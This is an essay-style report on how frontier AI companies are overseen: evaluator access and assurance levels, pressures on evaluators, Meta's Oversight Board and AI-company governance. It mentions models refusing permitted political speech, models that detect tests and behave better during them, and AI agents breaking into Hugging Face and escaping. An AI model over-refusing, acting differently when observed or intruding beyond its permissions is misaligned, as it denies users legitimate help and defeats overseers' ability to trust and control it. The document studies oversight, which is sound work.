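Readers of an evaluator's report need to know how much the evaluator checked and how much it took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this clear. Miles Brundage of AVERI led the paper, and several co-authors work for evaluators, including METR and Transluce.

At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly apply only to a particular AI system. Level 1 describes the best work evaluators were doing when the paper appeared in January 2026. Level 2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and it covers risks across the whole company. At levels 3 and 4, auditors would take still less for granted, and at level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

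Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include a model's inner workings, its training process, records of the company's computing use, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet possible, partly because the necessary technology does not exist.

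If a company claims to monitor every AI agent it uses internally, a level 1 auditor might read the company's description of its monitoring and test one system. At level 2, the auditor might also interview engineers and compare their answers with internal logs. At level 4, the auditor would have to establish that the company was not running a group of agents missing from the logs. This is very difficult because the company controls the computers and keeps the records.

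Most outside evaluators can send questions to a model and read its answers but cannot examine its internals, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). The Hugging Face investigators saw much more, including raw reasoning that companies rarely release. But they accepted OpenAI's assurance that the records were unredacted. They also studied roughly one week of one incident, so their inquiry lacked the breadth of level 2, though it had some of the same access.

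Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits go out of date. A company may change a model, or the software around it, within days of an audit. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after a major release or a serious incident.

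Even an auditor with excellent access may misjudge a model. NPR quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood as saying it is very hard to know whether results hold outside a test's specific settings. Models are also getting better at detecting tests, and may behave better during them as a result. Still, Mallen thinks evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of long-term goals beyond their current task.

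### Minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist covering how each evaluation was done and any conflicts of interest. The standard is voluntary, but several evaluators have adopted it, and SecureBio has based its own, more detailed rules on it.

The AEF-1 standard notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment and then received only four. SecureBio did not get more time under the standard, but because it filled in the disclosure, readers could see how rushed the work had been. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that companies often give only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

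In September 2026 the debate moved on to evaluators who work inside a company. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Six days later, the Forum published an open letter with its minimum conditions for such arrangements, which more than 200 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the signatories asked for four main things:

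1. **Access.** Evaluators should see as much as the company's own safety staff.
2. **Several evaluators.** A company should not rely on a single group.
3. **Editorial control.** Evaluators should decide what their reports say.
4. **Conflicts of interest.** Evaluators should disclose any conflicts and take real steps to reduce them.

Anthropic has partly met these conditions. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic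 cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

In an earlier project at Anthropic, METR was free to publish its conclusions but not its evidence. It studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In November, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was a large part of the reason. METR was fairly uncertain about the figure, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

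METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). This is a reasonable argument for keeping some details secret, but Anthropic chose which ones and had a commercial interest in the choice. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence was removed, so outsiders could at least see that something was missing.

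OpenAI signed its first agreements for embedded assessments on 16 November, with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI signed voluntarily. He also argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised in September, though it may satisfy the weaker White House accord. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it could still expand access to the level Altman promised.

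### The price of access

Companies can end these arrangements when they like. No law requires them to admit outside evaluators, and the EU's AI Act only recommends it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Relying on AI companies for access can affect what evaluators write. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees.

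An evaluator could give in to this pressure without being greedy or dishonest. Suppose it expects a company to let it examine ten more models over the next few years, and it thinks publishing a true but embarrassing paragraph has a 20% chance of ending the relationship. If it publishes, it will lose two future evaluations on average. An evaluator that cared only about safety might soften the paragraph to protect those evaluations, even if the company had never threatened anyone.

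METR's work at Anthropic suggests that the pressure is not always decisive. METR found that Anthropic had sped up, which was awkward for the company because its chief executive was calling for a slowdown and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Nobody outside METR can know, however, whether it left anything out to avoid conflict with the company.

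A rule against any past connection to the industry could leave an evaluator with nobody who understands the models. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

Making evaluations compulsory would give evaluators more leverage, though it might make companies less open. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they want only to satisfy a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan worries more that companies will arrange voluntary tests to reassure the public, which she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent. A law could address both concerns if it guaranteed access and left evaluators free to decide what to look for.

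### Money and staff

METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, while the leading companies employ thousands. In August it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Still, the Hugging Face investigators used $400,000 of computing in six days, equal to about 3% of METR's 2024 contributions. OpenAI paid for it, but an evaluator investigating a less cooperative company would have to pay for the computing itself.

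Donations avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays for its own evaluation, but donors can have interests too. Redwood has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. An evaluator can therefore refuse all company money and still depend partly on someone with a stake in a company. Few people give large sums to AI safety without knowing anyone in the industry, and Moskovitz's investment does not mean that he influences Redwood's findings.

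Accenture's conflict of interest is more direct, because Anthropic pays for its evaluation work and another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. Anthropic has said that funding for evaluations should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

Even a well-funded evaluator cannot make a company act on its findings. Even if Cotra is right about the threshold, Anthropic decides what to do about it. But if the threshold is part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow, a finding like Cotra's could give California's Attorney General a reason to investigate.

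### Pressure from companies and governments

Researchers who test AI models without permission can lose their accounts or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers asked companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google for a "safe harbor" to protect good-faith testing. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* explains that the companies applied their rules against misuse, such as generating misleading content, so broadly that they discouraged safety research. The companies need some rules against misuse, because a person trying to extract dangerous instructions from a model can look much like a researcher testing whether the model will provide them.

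In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. It was defending itself in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who wanted to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business, and a party to a lawsuit can use subpoenas much as a state can. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said his subpoena had made it almost impossible for the group to get insurance.

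OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode. Kwon's question was fair to ask of a group that had joined the case, but it hardly explains why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill. It was also less relevant to the Midas Project, which had taken no part in the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that what was happening "doesn't seem great".

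Employees who talk to evaluators may also be at risk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to bringing in outside assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the three had shared. But evaluators depend on frank conversations with employees, and even a justified dismissal could make those conversations rarer if staff do not know what they are allowed to share.

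Governments can put pressure on evaluators too. At the end of September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an investigation that covers METR as well as the leading AI companies (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* reports that the agency planned to seek testimony from METR's researchers. After its October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, the agency was also expected to subpoena outside organisations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

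The FTC says it is examining possible harm to consumers. METR is an obvious witness because both companies have used it to evaluate incidents. It may also have seen evidence that the companies kept out of its published reports. If the FTC obtained that evidence, it could use its enforcement powers to act on what a civic body had found.

METR also has good reasons to worry. Answering a federal investigation takes lawyers and staff time, which a company can afford more easily than a small non-profit. Companies may show evaluators less if they think the government will read it later. And because FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has accused the leading companies of using safety to lock out competitors, METR may wonder whether he sees it as a witness or as part of that effort. The FTC would ease this concern if it limited its questions to what METR knows about the incidents.

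### Did companies change their behaviour?

The clearest recent change is that Anthropic and OpenAI now let evaluators work inside the companies. Evaluators had wanted better access for years, and METR had just shown at OpenAI that outsiders could investigate a serious incident without revealing the company's secrets. But Amodei made his pledge after a summer of break-ins and after researchers had left his company with warnings about the technology. The Forum's letter came six days after the pledge, so it cannot have caused the pledge, though it may have influenced details such as OpenAI's decision to sign up four evaluators.

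METR's study of Anthropic may also have had some effect. In his response, McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and take new steps to strengthen safety and security. He did not say that METR had prompted either decision, and he wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, so Anthropic might have done both without the study.

The evidence of influence is stronger for one campaign than for any technical evaluation. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and outside experts published an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. They argued that the change would weaken the safeguards that held OpenAI to its charitable mission, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that its non-profit would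 stay in control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

OpenAI reversed a plan it had announced and cited civic pressure as one reason. This is stronger evidence of outside influence than a change that simply follows a critical report. But Musk was suing over the same plan, and the attorneys general could have gone to court to stop it. The campaigners' arguments may have mattered mainly because officials with that power were listening.

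## What has Meta's Oversight Board shown?

The campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring had to persuade someone with the power to act. Meta's Oversight Board has some power of its own because Meta promised to obey certain rulings. The board has been deciding cases about Facebook and Instagram posts since 2020, and several of its members now think AI companies should copy much of its design.

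### From appeal to ruling

Mark Zuckerberg announced the idea for the Board in 2018, when Facebook was in trouble over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and its part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. "We were born out of utter crisis," says Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer and Board member, in *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (2026), a podcast discussion with the legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Kate Klonick.

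A case usually begins when a user appeals against Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up. Meta can also refer difficult cases itself. The Board chooses a few cases and considers whether Meta followed its own published rules, and then whether those rules respect international human rights law. It can therefore find that Meta applied a rule correctly but that the rule conflicts with human rights law.

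Suppose Meta's software removes a doctor's photograph of a rash because it mistakes the picture for nudity. The Board can order Meta to restore the photograph, and Meta must comply. The Board can also recommend that a person check removals of medical pictures. Meta has 60 days to respond, but it can reject the recommendation.

The Oversight Board (2026) describes its members as 20 experts from around the world. The Board, not Meta, now recruits them. Yoshino recalls going through about 12 rounds of interviews and repeatedly asking whether the rulings were really binding, because he did not want to be a "heat shield" for Meta.

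Meta funds the Board through a trust. It committed $130 million in 2020, another $150 million in 2022 and at least $30 million a year for three years from 2024, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money it has paid in if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to pay in more. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, was referring fewer cases and might stop paying after 2028. In May the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced in *META REAFFIRMS COMMITMENT TO OVERSIGHT BOARD WITH ADDITIONAL FUNDING* that new money would secure its work through 2028, but nobody has promised funding after that.

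### The record in numbers

The Board has received millions of appeals and published a little over 200 decisions, or around 40 a year. Klonick, who followed the Board's creation from inside Meta, thinks critics make too much of this gap, because many appeals concern simple mistakes that Meta is willing to correct, and a body that sets precedents does not need to hear them all. That is fair, but almost everyone who appeals to the Board still gets no ruling.

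The share of rulings that go against Meta is a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong, because the Board picks its cases. Appeals Centre Europe, which the Board's trust helped to found, takes ordinary disputes in bulk and received more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong overall either, because users choose which decisions to appeal. If a platform got 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and users appealed 80 decisions, including 48 of the wrong ones, a perfect reviewer would overturn 60% of the appeals even though the platform's error rate was 5%.

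Yoshino says Meta has always complied with the Board's binding rulings. In at least one risky case, the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, appeared to threaten his opponents with violence. Meta took it down, although Board members worried that he would throw Facebook out of the country. Most of the rulings require much less of Meta, and Yoshino calls many of the underlying errors "knuckleheaded things that somehow flew under the wire".

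He thinks the recommendations have mattered more. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) counts 317 since 2021 and gives a success rate of 74%. That figure covers recommendations that Meta has carried out, is carrying out or "reports as work it already does". The last group may involve no change, and a request to clarify one sentence counts as much as a request to rewrite a policy. According to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, but a response can be a refusal.

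What happened to users afterwards is a better measure, but it is available for only some recommendations. In one, the Board asked Meta to tell people more clearly when it had removed their content after a government reported it. Turner, writing for Meta, says that over a year the share of affected users who received such a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Meta collected those figures itself.

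The Oversight Board has cost Meta more than $280 million, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. That is roughly $1.4 million for each published decision, although the money also paid for the board's recommendations, and the board's trust may not have spent all of it.

### AI labels and the end of fact-checking

Meta's labels on AI-made pictures and videos are probably the Board's best-known achievement. Yoshino traces them to a case about a manipulated video of President Biden, after which Meta agreed in 2024 to add them. Meta could have refused, because the Board had only recommended them.

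The labels have not worked very well. In *Oversight Board urges Meta to toughen rules on AI-generated content and deepfakes*, Thubron describes a fake video of damaged buildings in Haifa, Israel. Several users reported it, but Meta did not review it, and it stayed up without a high-risk label until the Board stepped in. The system often relies on users to disclose that they used AI, which someone spreading a hoax is unlikely to do. In September 2026 the Board ruled on a video that attributed invented remarks about refugees to a Scottish politician. The uploader had not disclosed the use of AI, so that video had no label either. Meta removed it after the ruling, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026).

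Meta made a much larger change without the Board. In January 2025, Zuckerberg ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, loosened the rules on hate speech and gave up most proactive moderation. He reportedly led the changes himself after meeting President-elect Donald Trump. The Board's co-chair Michael McConnell told Fortune (2025) that one of the rule changes "came as a surprise to us". A coalition of more than 250 rights advocates, fact-checkers and others called on the Board's members to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*.

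The Board continued its work, and later criticised Meta for not considering the possible harm. It also accepted a request to advise on introducing Community Notes in other countries. Community Notes replaced fact-checking and lets users add context to posts. The Board could therefore influence how Meta extended the new policy abroad, but it had no say in whether Meta adopted it.

Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the case of Hun Sen's video shows that Meta sometimes obeys the Board even when doing so is risky. But Meta had promised to obey rulings on single posts and had never promised to consult the Board before making major policy changes. An AI company could set up a similar board, follow its advice on what a chatbot should refuse to discuss, and still drop a central safety commitment without telling the board. Anthropic weakened such a commitment in February 2026, and a board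 with the same powers as Meta's could have done little more than complain.

### What the members want for AI

The founders hoped that other social media companies would join the Board or copy it, but none has. Yoshino and his colleagues approached several and got "one door slammed in our face after another". Rivals thought Meta controlled the Board and worried about their secrets. They could also read its published opinions for free, so they had little reason to pay for the Board. Klonick adds that other platforms were not in as much trouble as Facebook had been in 2018.

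The Board has a second chance to expand because of AI. Some AI companies have privately said they would be open to working with it, according to Engadget, but Meta must agree to any change in the Board's governing documents. As of April 2026, Meta had not agreed. Meta may not want a body that has spent years learning about its internal systems to advise its competitors.

The Board has also begun to study AI models on its own initiative. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), researchers asked ten models, including one of Meta's, to produce politically critical material. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive laws. They often cited local laws, even though the researchers were in Australia, where those laws do not apply. The Board has no formal means of making the other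 companies respond, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

The most detailed proposal comes from Yoshino and another member, Ronaldo Lemos, who wrote in Tech Policy Press in July 2026. They want AI companies to set up outside bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. Each body would have:

- irrevocable funding
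- members from around the world, with fixed and staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without good cause
- a standard that the company cannot change when it becomes inconvenient, such as human rights law or a charter
- a clear division between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply to both

The Board itself falls short of parts of this. Meta can revoke the Board's funding until it has paid the money. Yoshino says that if the Board were starting today, many companies would pay into it, though he would not want one body to oversee them all.

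In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a Board member to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A company similarly binds itself when it funds a board before knowing what the board will decide. Earlier that year, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel had criticised Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, as "about vibes, not rights". According to Yoshino and Lemos's summary, she objects that the document gives users no rights and gives nobody the power to enforce it.

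The Board then addressed AI companies in an open letter of 1 October, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the letter said that any overseer needs a diverse membership, must not work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees. Three weeks later, a Board co-chair, Aswad, questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's arrangements with outside evaluators would amount to meaningful oversight.

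These members have an interest in the answer, since their main funder may leave after 2028 and AI companies could replace it. But they know better than most people what it is like to oversee a company that funds them. The Oversight Board concedes in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

Critics also worry that a private board delays government regulation by making a company look responsible. Yoshino has seen no evidence of this, and notes that the Board did not delay the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. This is a good answer for Europe but a weaker one for the United States, where nobody can tell which laws Congress might have passed if Meta had looked worse. Yoshino and Lemos consider legislation necessary but slow, and do not propose their boards as a substitute for it.

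### Can a court oversee a model?

Meta can restore a post four months after wrongly removing it and undo most of the damage. But an AI developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot get them back from everyone who has copied them, even if an oversight board later rules against the release.

Harm can also occur before a company has made any decision that a user could appeal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so no user had a decision to contest. A board that waits for complaints also depends on someone knowing they have one, and in the hypothetical break-in described earlier, the victim noticed nothing.

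A board could review models before release, but that takes time. Suppose a review lasts 90 days. If it starts on release day, millions of people may have used the model before the board rules, and the developer may already be working on a replacement. If it starts 90 days earlier, the hold-out problem returns, and a law would probably be needed to make competitors wait too.

Frazier raises the issue of expertise. Deciding whether a post encourages suicide is easy compared with deciding whether a company should build an agent that could replace thousands of workers. A board could hire evaluators to explain the technical evidence, but it would still have to choose how much risk to accept. Human rights law has a developed set of tests for restrictions on speech but gives much less guidance on whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a model helping someone make a weapon is too high.

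Yoshino replies that the Board's independence, outside standard and published reasons are more worth copying than its procedure for individual posts. Owono, his colleague on the Board, goes further in Just Security. She thinks a body that reacts only to individual cases is "structurally too slow for AI", and wants oversight bodies to have the mandate and resources to look for emerging risks. Meta's Board already has something close to this in its policy opinions, which can deal with a change before it happens, but Meta decides when to ask for one. An AI board would need the right to open its own inquiries, and a list of steps the company could not take until the board had answered.

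Some AI disputes suit a court-like body such as Meta's Oversight Board. A user whose account an AI company has closed can appeal much as a user whose post was removed can, and the Board recently took its first case on disabled accounts. A journalist whose chatbot refuses to discuss a dictator can appeal in the same way.

A court-like body could also interpret a developer's written promises. For example, an independent board could hear arguments from Anthropic and METR's Ajeya Cotra about whether the company has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, then publish a ruling. The board would not have to design tests, but it would need to see the evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's report.

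### Boards inside AI companies

AI companies have mostly put their checks inside the corporate structure. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, as Caputo (2024) explains in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, and their main power is to appoint directors. According to Yoshino and Lemos, directors appointed by the Trust now make up a majority of Anthropic's board.

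A board of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trustees have indirect power over Dario Amodei. To stop a particular release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or choose new ones. This could change the company's direction over time, but it would be little use against a launch only days away.

The trustees' position is also rather weak. They serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override them through powers that few outsiders understand. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, which Yoshino finds "really alarming" in a company that talks so much about transparency. If Anthropic goes public, many of the shareholders who can override the trustees may care more about profit than its current investors do.

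OpenAI began as a non-profit and kept a non-profit board in charge after it created a for-profit arm in 2019. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. After the employees revolted, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Caputo writes that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left over the following months.

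Many people took this as proof that a non-profit board cannot control a company worth billions. Another reading is that the directors made a mistake and the employees corrected it. A law firm's investigation and OpenAI's new board both cleared Altman, according to The Decoder, although the new directors owed their seats to his return. On either reading, the old board had all the legal power it needed to dismiss Altman, but its decision did not last because it could not make anyone stay and work without him. It had also told the staff very little about what he had done. A reasoned public decision of the kind Yoshino and Lemos recommend might have won some of them over, but they also had a financial stake in the company's success.

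OpenAI's non-profit continued as the OpenAI Foundation after the company restructured in October 2025. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove the directors of the profit-making company, and its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. On paper, that is a more direct way to stop a dangerous product than Anthropic's trustees have. The committee does not publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has used or threatened to use this power. Owono notes that the committee's existence did not prevent OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, despite calls for caution from former employees and others.

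A committee can only stop what it hears about. According to Caputo, in 2024 a technical team at OpenAI tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a safety advisory group, which decided whether to take the matter to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and they had no protection from dismissal. If the team thought a model could help hackers and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board had a veto but relied for its information on people the chief executive had chosen.

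Caputo proposed that the board approve appointments to the group, protect its members from dismissal and set aside money for their work that did not depend on the company's growth. He borrowed these ideas from independent federal agencies such as the FTC. The *Slaughter* ruling has since ended the protection from dismissal at the FTC, but a company can still give it to its safety staff by contract.

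More companies will soon face this choice. The committees promised in the White House accord are to be independent and may sit within or alongside a company's board, according to Report.az's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026). Such a committee could avoid the weakness Caputo found at OpenAI by having the auditors report directly to it, as long as the chief executive does not choose the auditors.

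## Whom does a civic overseer speak for?

An oversight committee can have independent members, secure funding and auditors who report straight to it, and still have no right to decide how much danger the public should live with. This hardly matters while the committee only publishes opinions, but it matters a great deal if its decisions bind companies, as Owono proposes for civic bodies.

### The objection

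The case against binding civic oversight has three premises:

1. Overseeing a powerful company means making choices for the public, such as how much risk to accept in return for new medicines.
2. Only someone whom the public has chosen, directly or through its elected representatives, has the right to make such choices binding.
3. The public has not chosen the civic overseer.

If all three are true, a civic overseer has no right to bind a company on the public's behalf. A company can agree to obey an overseer, as Meta did for some of its Oversight Board's rulings, but that doesn't mean the public has consented.

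Suppose a new model would speed up drug research enough to save 2,000 lives a year, but would also raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack on hospitals from 1% to 2%. An evaluator can estimate both figures, but two people who accept the estimates may still disagree about releasing the model, particularly if one of them is waiting for a new drug.

This argument applies equally to companies. No voter chose Dario Amodei or Sam Altman, and they make such decisions whenever they release a model. But that is a reason to give the decision to an elected government rather than to a non-profit.

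### Authority from expertise

One response is that an overseer does not have to represent the public to make decisions. On this view, it earns its authority by knowing the subject and getting good results, much as a ship's pilot does without being elected by the passengers.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, thinks this confuses performing well with being authorised. His main example is social media, which let far more people publish and organise, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. An AI overseer could likewise make excellent decisions and still leave people asking who put it in charge.

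Private bodies often answer that question by imitating public ones. They write rules in legal language, appoint professional decision-makers and hear appeals. Abiri's main example is Meta's Oversight Board. He accepts that court-like procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they justify only how a company uses its power, not why it should have that power. He also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which a company publishes rules or holds consultations that have no practical effect.

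Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that power is rightful, and that belief can be mistaken. He cites a study in China in which the forms of law made even online censorship seem more legitimate, without independent courts or guaranteed rights. Public acceptance therefore cannot prove that an overseer has the right to decide, but an overseer without public acceptance will struggle to get anyone to obey.

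Surveys suggest that the public can trust experts without wanting them in charge. The EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, surveyed 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025. According to its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. But when asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% of respondents chose the Swiss government, only 17% chose independent bodies such as NGOs and expert committees, and 27% did not know.

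Americans may answer differently because they trust their government less. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) mentions a survey in which Americans preferred independent experts to both the federal government and the industry on AI guardrails.

Judges are a better precedent for expert authority than ships' pilots. Grant and Keohane (2005) point out in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* that a judge has a duty to resist the people who appointed her when they want her to bend the law. So an official can be legitimate without doing what the public wants in each case. But somebody with authority still gave the judge her office and set its limits. Expertise is a good reason for a legislature to give an overseer wide discretion, but an expert overseer still needs the legislature to authorize it.

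### Authority from the people affected

Another reply is that an overseer needs the public's authority, but that this authority need not come from an election. People who bear the consequences of a decision have a claim to take part in it, so a body that includes them may have a right to decide.

Grant and Keohane describe two models of accountability that explain much of this disagreement. Under *delegation*, people with power answer to those who entrusted them with it. Under *participation*, they answer to those whom their actions affect. By the delegation model, World Bank officials are right to think that campaign groups are accountable to nobody, while the officials answer to their superiors and ultimately to member states. The campaign groups think the bank is unaccountable because it does not answer to the poor people its projects affect, and they are right by the participation model.

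The same argument arises over AI. If an escaped AI agent copies a patient's hospital records, the agent's developer has harmed someone who never entrusted anything to it. Under participation, the developer is accountable to her because it harmed her. Under delegation, she must rely on her government, which its voters have authorized to regulate the developer.

Participation helps a civic body only if the people affected take part themselves. Grant and Keohane write that campaign groups "claim to speak" for them, but often nothing supports that claim. A non-profit's directors may choose their own successors, and its donors can stop giving if they dislike its work, but the people it defends usually cannot dismiss anyone. Even a group with voting members speaks mainly for those who joined. This criticism applies more to campaigners than to evaluators, since an evaluator such as METR does not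 claim to represent the public.

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, designed a test for government policies that would also suit non-profits. It compares the groups a document names with the people who have seats on the body behind it. A campaign that says it defends workers whom AI may replace would show a large gap if lawyers and computer scientists held every seat on its board. The board could still give those workers excellent help, but it couldn't consent to anything on their behalf, such as by agreeing with a developer that a certain number of lost jobs was acceptable.

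### Informing without commanding

A civic body can also avoid the objection by giving up the power to issue binding decisions, on the view that oversight need not mean making choices for the public. METR reported what had happened in the Hugging Face break-in without ordering anyone to act. Like a newspaper, an evaluator needs no mandate to publish an investigation.

This seems to be the most secure defence of the civic bodies that exist now, but it requires giving up the binding powers Owono wants for her boards. It also weakens as other people come to rely on an overseer's findings. Suppose a law bans the sale of any AI model that fails an approved evaluator's security test, and the evaluator fails any model that breaks into a protected server in more than 3 of 100 attempts. The evaluator only publishes a result, but by setting the limit at 3 instead of 10, it decides which models people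 can buy.

The legislature could set the limit in law and leave the evaluator to measure against it. This works when a single number can measure the danger. In practice, though, evaluators also decide which dangers to test for, and a legislature would struggle to list them all in advance. If evaluators had to publish their proposed tests and get officials to approve them, their choices would have some authority, and legislators wouldn't have to do the technical work.

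### Choosing citizens by lot

A citizens' assembly answers the objection most directly, because it lets members of the public make the judgement themselves. Flanigan and Volić (2026) explain in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* that organisers usually invite a large random sample of residents and then draw the members by lot from those who volunteer. This final lottery needs demographic quotas because volunteers tend to be older and better educated than the population.

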